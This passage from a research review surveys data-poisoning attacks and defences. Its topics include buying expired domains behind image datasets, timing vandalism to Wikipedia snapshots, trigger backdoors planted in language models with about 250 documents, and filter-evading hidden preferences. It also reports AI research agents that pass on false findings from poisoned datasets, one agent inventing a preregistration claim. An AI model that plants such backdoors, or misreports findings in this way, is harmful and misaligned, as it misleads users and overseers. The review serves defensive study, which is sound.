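Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

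An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. That is far more than an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of attempts. When they instead tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

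They also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. Their server returned only error messages, but it logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. One domain in CC-3M had a new owner and different pictures, and the owner was using it to show advertisements.

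Split-view poisoning can defeat a defender who selects data by date. A 2021 list of image addresses correctly records when the maintainer found each image, but the file that a user downloads in 2023 may be new. A defender who trusts everything on the list because it predates an attack would let in poison made afterwards, so the defender needs a date for the file itself rather than for its address.

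A hash provides that link. If the maintainer publishes the SHA-256 hash of each image, the user can discard every download that doesn't match. But the maintainer has to calculate the hashes while collecting the images. Hashes calculated on the day of release would not have revealed any COYO-700M image that an attacker had already replaced.

The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize, crop and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes to a picture, would keep most of these, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one. Archiving the original images would avoid the loss, if the maintainer could solve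 the storage and legal problems.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Conversely, an archive can preserve poison that the live site has already removed. Developers of language models often train on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia forbids them to crawl its pages and offers regular snapshots instead. If a vandal changes an article just before a snapshot, the snapshot keeps the change even if a moderator undoes it on the live site ten minutes later.

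The attacker has to know when the snapshot software will copy the article, which Carlini and colleagues found easy to predict. Snapshots of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in order of their identification numbers at a steady pace. They could use the timing of the previous snapshot to estimate when the software would copy a given article, usually to within an hour. About 32% of the edits that moderators reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

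From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. Of 35 other languages, 22 were more exposed, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. These estimates come from records of past edits, because the researchers didn't want to vandalise Wikipedia. An attacker who edited that many articles would run into edit limits and account bans, so the estimates are more relevant to an attack on a few chosen articles.

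Hashes don't help here, since the hash of the snapshot would match the vandalised text. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing:

- **Random order.** If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't tell when to edit. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so an edit at a random time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). An attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts would do better.
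- **Delayed release.** Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that survives would fall from 50% to 10%.

Both work best on articles that many people watch. A vandal could choose an obscure article or a language with few moderators, or make changes that look correct to a human reader. Crawls of the whole web have no moderators to wait for.

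### Voting among models from different periods

Limits on time can also protect a model without a trusted set. Wang and Feizi assume, as described earlier, that attackers can't directly set an example's date, though an attacker could delay a clean example by blocking its publication and submitting it again later.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, resembles the micromodels of 2008 in training a separate model on each period. Here, however, the vote decides the final prediction instead of removing data:

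1. At the end of each period, such as a month, train a new model on the data from the last n periods.
2. Keep the latest k models.
3. Give each new input the label that most of these models choose.

Suppose that there are five models, each trained on one month, and two possible labels, A and B. From oldest to newest, the models vote A, B, A, A and A for some input, so the prediction is A. If an attack began at most one month before the end of data collection, only the newest model can contain poison. If it began at most two months before, the two newest can. In the worst case, every model that may be poisoned would have voted A without the attack and votes B with it, or the other way round:

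| Months that may be poisoned | Votes of the older models | Worst case for A | Is the prediction certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 for A, 1 for B | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 for A, 1 for B | 2 to 3 | No |

In general, a prediction of A is certified if, for every other label B:

older votes for A ≥ older votes for B + number of models that may be poisoned

A needs one more vote if the defender breaks ties in favour of B. A prediction is certified if no attack within the time limit could change it. A prediction may still be wrong with a certificate or correct without one.

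The rule holds whether or not the data already contain poison, so investigators can use it when they suspect an attack. In the example, an attack that changed this prediction must have begun at least two months before data collection ended, so they have to look further back than the last month.

The defender can also limit how long an attack lasts instead of how early it starts. A month-long attack might have happened at any point, so the defender has to check every month. Training each model on a longer period makes this harder. If each model learns from three months of data, a single poisoned month can affect three models.

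Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The models had to sort each headline into one of 41 categories. For each of the last 35 months, they could learn only from headlines from earlier months, as in real use. One model trained on only the latest available month classified 54.09% of headlines correctly.

The vote was almost as accurate with 24 models, each trained on one month. For a "sizable share" of the headlines, measured against that 54.09%, the prediction was both correct and certified against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before data collection ended. The corresponding limit on an attack's duration was 6 to 9 months. The experiment included no attack, since the certificates follow from the votes.

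The certificates are only as reliable as the dates they depend on. HuffPost sets its own publication dates, so a contributor can't backdate a headline. The certificates would mean little for a site where authors can choose the dates, or for a list of images where the dates apply to the web addresses rather than the images.

### When the trusted data are old

Taking a trusted set only from before any plausible attack has a cost, because the world changes. Wang and Feizi measured how accuracy on clean headlines depended on the age of the training data:

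| Category | Trained on the latest month | Trained on the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |
| All 41 categories | 54.09% | 53.15% |

The longer period always included the latest month, so the older headlines must have worsened the results in world news and politics. Part of the change may come from how HuffPost sorted its articles, since it added and dropped categories over time. Travel and college headlines changed less, and in those categories the models benefited from having more examples. The overall figure dropped by less than one percentage point, which hides these differences between categories.

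Old data can also mislead a validation-based defence, much as RONI might reject a new type of spam. Suppose that a trusted set contains 1,000 headlines from 2018. Ten of them mention "corona", all referring to the beer, and belong under "food". In 2020, a defender tests a new batch of headlines in which "corona" refers to the virus and the label is "health". A model trained on the batch puts the ten beer headlines under "health", so its accuracy on the trusted set falls by one percentage point. The trusted set has no headlines about the virus, so this accuracy doesn't reflect what the model has learned about them. The defender therefore rejects a batch that would have improved the model on current news.

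Detectors that compare suspect data with clean examples can make a similar mistake, because a new topic looks unlike any of those examples. Wang and Feizi provide evidence that the data drifted, but they didn't test either kind of detector on their headlines, so their results don't show how many legitimate headlines a defence would reject.

One remedy is to move the cut-off forward, for example by adding data to the trusted set once they are six months old and nobody has reported a problem. This is the same method as the delayed snapshot with a longer delay, and an attacker who plans more than six months ahead can get past it. A longer wait is safer but leaves the trusted set further out of date. A defender could also have people check a few recent examples, then measure how each rejected batch affects accuracy on them. If the batch lowers accuracy on the old data but raises it on the recent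 examples, it is more likely to cover a new topic than to be poisoned, though a targeted attack or a backdoor could produce the same result.

### Official guidance and adoption

Governments now recommend keeping such records. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and several partners issued *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It is aimed at defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Its recommendations include digitally signing trusted revisions of data, tracking provenance and using trusted computing infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

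According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guide covers three risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift. Measures against poisoning and drift can conflict, since a developer who trains only on old, well-documented data avoids recent poison but suffers more from drift.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy reports that detecting a backdoor requires some assumption about the attack. This is a reason to record provenance along with the data, because provenance can support such an assumption, for instance by narrowing down which accounts or dates an attacker could have used.

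Much less evidence exists about what developers do in practice. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, the maintainers of six, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains.

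Published hashes help only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection could verify them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no cryptographic hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots, but the paper doesn't report a change to the procedure. These findings date from around 2023, and practice may have improved since.

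### AI agents that audit datasets

Scientists increasingly let AI agents find and analyse data, so an agent may have to judge a dataset's provenance without a person checking it. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) tested how well agents do this. The attack poisons the data an agent analyses, not the data it was trained on, so the model is unchanged but its research reaches a false conclusion.

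They took real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety, altered each to support a false claim, and wrote misleading descriptions of them. They put the altered versions in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Without mentioning any dataset, they then asked the agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running models current at the time) to research each topic.

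Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% and flagged a problem in only 6%. In almost half of the runs, the final report presented the false findings without a caveat. One agent stated that the researchers behind a poisoned dataset had preregistered their study, which nobody had claimed.

A second set of 450 runs compared three conditions, with 150 runs each. The first gave the agents only a short research request. The second added instructions to act as a rigorous and critical scientist. The third kept those instructions and added a five-part audit: look for papers that cite the dataset, check its downloads and other signs of popularity, look for statistical anomalies, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it.

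| Instructions | False findings reported without caveat | Poisoning fully detected | Fully or partly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical scientist | 16.67% | 14.00% | 30.67% |
| Critical scientist and provenance audit | 0% | 58.67% | 77.33% |

Given only the short request, the agents fully or partly detected the poisoning in 8% of runs. Detection was partial when an agent noticed the false statistics but blamed them on poor methods instead of manipulation.

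The audit was a large improvement, but the agents still used the poisoned dataset in 40% of the audited runs. In 8.67% of the audited runs, some of the false results reached the report, with a caveat or a partial detection. The audit also warned against using a legitimate dataset in three of the 150 runs, a false-positive rate of 2%. Every run had a poisoned dataset that the agents could find. If only one project in 1,000 encountered one and the rates stayed the same, about 4% of the warnings would be correct.

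The provenance audit relied heavily on the content of the data. Gyevnár and colleagues found that inconsistency with related datasets was the best predictor of a high risk score, followed by statistical anomalies. Citations and popularity were weaker predictors. These results partly reflect how the agents weighed their own five checks, since the agents also assigned the risk scores. But popularity is poor evidence of origin anyway, because an attacker can download a dataset repeatedly or create accounts to praise it. A comparison with related datasets is harder to manipulate, unless the attacker has poisoned those too.

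## 2024–2026: Checking the training data of language models

An agent can audit one dataset at a time, but a language model learns from text by very many authors. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), mostly in text from the web. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a much smaller set of instructions and answers.

Most validation-based defences require too much computation for pretraining. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each, and nobody can retrain a large model to test each one. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, calls manual screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

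The developer also has to decide what to measure, because no single accuracy figure covers a model that writes code, translates and answers medical questions. A common choice is the average loss on held-out text, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a certain share, such as 0.1%. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce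 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the standard training set for each size (about 20 tokens per parameter):

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
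|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But these backdoors were simple, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

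A test on average loss has almost no chance of detecting poison that makes up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Clean validation text doesn't activate the backdoor. If the validation text came from the same corpus and had the same share of poison, learning the backdoor might lower the loss on every poisoned token by 10, a huge change, but the average would fall by only 0.000016. Because the loss would fall, the poisoned model would score slightly better.

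Testing documents one at a time would probably fail even if the defender knew the trigger and could do the retraining, because the 250 documents can hide one another, as the two poisons do in the dog-and-cat example.

### False medical claims

Standard benchmarks can also miss poison that has no trigger. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the research, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. A defender could in principle detect such damage by asking the model about the affected topics, but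 would have to know which topics to ask about.

Alber and colleagues then checked the models' outputs against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. This check found 91.9% of the harmful outputs. The review reports a precision of 81.3%, but the F1 score it reports, 85.7%, implies a precision of about 80.3%.

The graph is a trusted reference for checking answers rather than training data, so it can stop a false claim whatever its cause. But it doesn't show which documents the model learned the claim from or whether anyone planted them. It also works only in fields where someone has built such a graph.

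### Filters fitted to trusted text

Developers already filter pretraining text, often with a classifier that favours documents resembling a trusted source such as Wikipedia. These filters can remove poison that reads badly. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested undisguised poisoned documents, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated them all low quality.

Natural-looking poison is harder to filter out. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced readers' comments in copies of web pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed the filters with planted comments and 7.2% with the original ones. As a poison detector, the filters would barely distinguish poisoned pages from the originals,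 with a true-positive rate of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%.

Some poison that passes the checks may do little harm in the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.001% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, these rates fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. The test covered only three pairs of companies and fairly small models.

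Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from less natural poison, such as repeated instructions, but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the false claims.

### Restricting pretraining data by source

A developer who accepted text only from trusted publishers would have to give up most of it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Even Wikipedia isn't entirely safe, since its snapshots can preserve vandalism.

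Graf and colleagues suggest narrower restrictions:

- Remove readers' comments, or filter them separately from the rest of the page.
- Give less weight to pages that let people post without logging in.
- Compare copies of a page from different crawls, and treat comments that have appeared in between as riskier.

The last of these measures uses the older copy as a dated reference, which helps only if the copy predates the attacker's post. The first would probably remove little text, since comments appeared on only 3.4% of the 181,857 pages in their sample. But on forums, wikis and review sites, user-submitted text is the main content. Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these measures, so their detection and false-positive rates are unknown.

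### Small proxy models

A developer could also apply the 2017 device test to sources of text, using small models as proxies for the large one. The evidence on whether this would catch poison in pretraining data is indirect.

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, a small model can learn the same backdoor as a large one and could serve as a proxy for testing data. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the 600-million-parameter model takes about 1/470 as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter one. But the small model's 12 billion tokens are only 4.6% of the large model's corpus, and a random sample of that size would contain about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few for the backdoor to work. The proxy therefore has to train on everything from the suspect source, and testing 470 sources this way would take about as much compute as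 training the large model.

The developer also needs a test that reveals the difference between the two models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares poisoned models with clean ones that have the same design, training schedule and number of tokens, measuring their loss on clean validation text and on validation text with the same kind of poison as the training data. A defender who doesn't know the attack has only the clean text to test on.

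A small proxy model could also raise false alarms, because a source that visibly biases it may hardly affect a large model. In the company-preference experiment with 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

### Testing fine-tuning data by training on it

Retraining takes much less compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so a developer could treat each contractor's data as a segment and fine-tune with and without it.

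A developer who tests a contractor's data by fine-tuning on it alone could miss a backdoor that would appear in the full training mixture. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, but that mixing in clean examples with the same task and format can make it reliable. If every example contains the trigger and a bad answer, the data doesn't show that the bad answers depend on the trigger until clean examples without it are added. Adding the contractor's data to similar trusted examples is therefore a better test, although the developer still needs an input that activates the backdoor.

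### Tracing bad outputs to fine-tuning examples

Influence estimates avoid retraining, but those based on trusted prompts miss backdoors, just as clean validation text does. Researchers therefore often start from a bad output the model has already produced.

Results vary widely with the method. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), influence functions detected poisoned examples well when the examples all shared one trigger, but became less accurate as the number of triggers increased. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the examples worked better. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a similar gap on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar, while a representation-based method reached nearly 100% precision.

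Long outputs cause another problem because they mix harmful content with ordinary phrases that the model learned from clean data. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) therefore uses a moderation classifier to find some clearly unsafe training examples, then looks for others with a similar influence. This works only if unsafe content is visible in at least some examples. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) makes the task more realistic by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones. Its harder version includes safe refusals that resemble the unsafe examples in style.

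*GradSentry* (2026) detects poisoned examples without needing a bad output or a trusted set. It measures how evenly the strength of each example's gradient is spread over different directions and removes examples with an unusually even spread, which was typical of the poisoned ones. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and the paper leaves pretraining to further research.

Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors by leaving out the Hessian and calculating gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after learning to write insecure code. An insecure training example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen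 model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They then removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning set that most resembled unsafe answers in its gradients. When models were trained on the rest, the success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers fell by up to 22%. Nobody had planted the data that weakened safety, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds deliberate poison. Removing a fifth of the set would also be a very imprecise way to get rid of 250 poisoned examples, because even if it caught them all, they would make up only about 0.13% of the 188,000 examples removed.

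### Poison that filters can't distinguish from clean text

Filters that work on ordinary backdoors can fail completely on subtler poison. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used a language model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the preferred subject or showed a detectable preference. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired the preference.

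They tried a filter that compares word frequencies with those in trusted text, and another that asks a language model to look for suspicious examples. The table shows the share of examples each filter flagged, with the range over four subjects for the hidden preference:

| Filter | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden preference | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
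| Language-model judge | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

Giving the defender more information hardly helped. The word-frequency filter found at most 5.4% of the poison when its reference was a clean version of the same dataset. A judge given the subject and method of the attack found at most 5.8%. Even a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped only one of four attacks.

Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of their strongest defences as marginal, but rewriting every answer with another model sometimes had a larger effect. In tests on GPT-4.1 Mini, this rewriting cut the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

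These datasets consisted entirely of poison, which is far more than most attackers could supply. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the share of poisoned examples, rather than their number, determined the attack's success. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The near-constant count therefore does not apply to all poisoning attacks, and clean data can dilute this one. The attack also worked for more subjects on larger models, so a test with a small proxy model could miss it.

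### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A developer can also check the fine-tuned model for changes in behaviour. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score. They tested eight attacks whose examples each looked harmless, and five benign datasets, with 20 audits of each. The table shows the share of audits of attacks that the agent flagged at different false-positive rates:

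| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data, both models and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| These plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The benchmark did badly on its own because many attacks stay hidden until someone uses the right trigger or code. The agent could work out what to try by reading the training data. However, the 56.2% figure is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Each row includes only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm, and a threshold strict enough to avoid it would reduce detection to 6.2%. The third row is less sensitive.

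Some audits don't require the training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) calls searching large datasets for poison costly and impractical. It instead tests summarisation models by changing a document slightly without altering its meaning. Poisoned models rely too heavily on particular positions in the text, so changes to the opening sentences degrade their summaries much more.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for attacks that insert chosen content whenever a user requests a certain task, such as naming a particular place in every short poem. Their method treats the model from before fine-tuning as the trusted reference:

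1. Give both models prompts from 141 tasks and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token.
2. Select the three tasks on which the models differ most.
3. Sample answers to those tasks from both models, and look for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original model's.
4. Flag the model if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task.

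The last two steps are necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, most of them trained on 10 to 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. They report few false positives on clean models and found that detection closely followed the attack's strength. With a threshold of 60%, an attack that affects 40% of answers would usually go undetected. The method also can't find poison from pretraining that already affects the original model's answers, because it ignores any phrase that both models produce.
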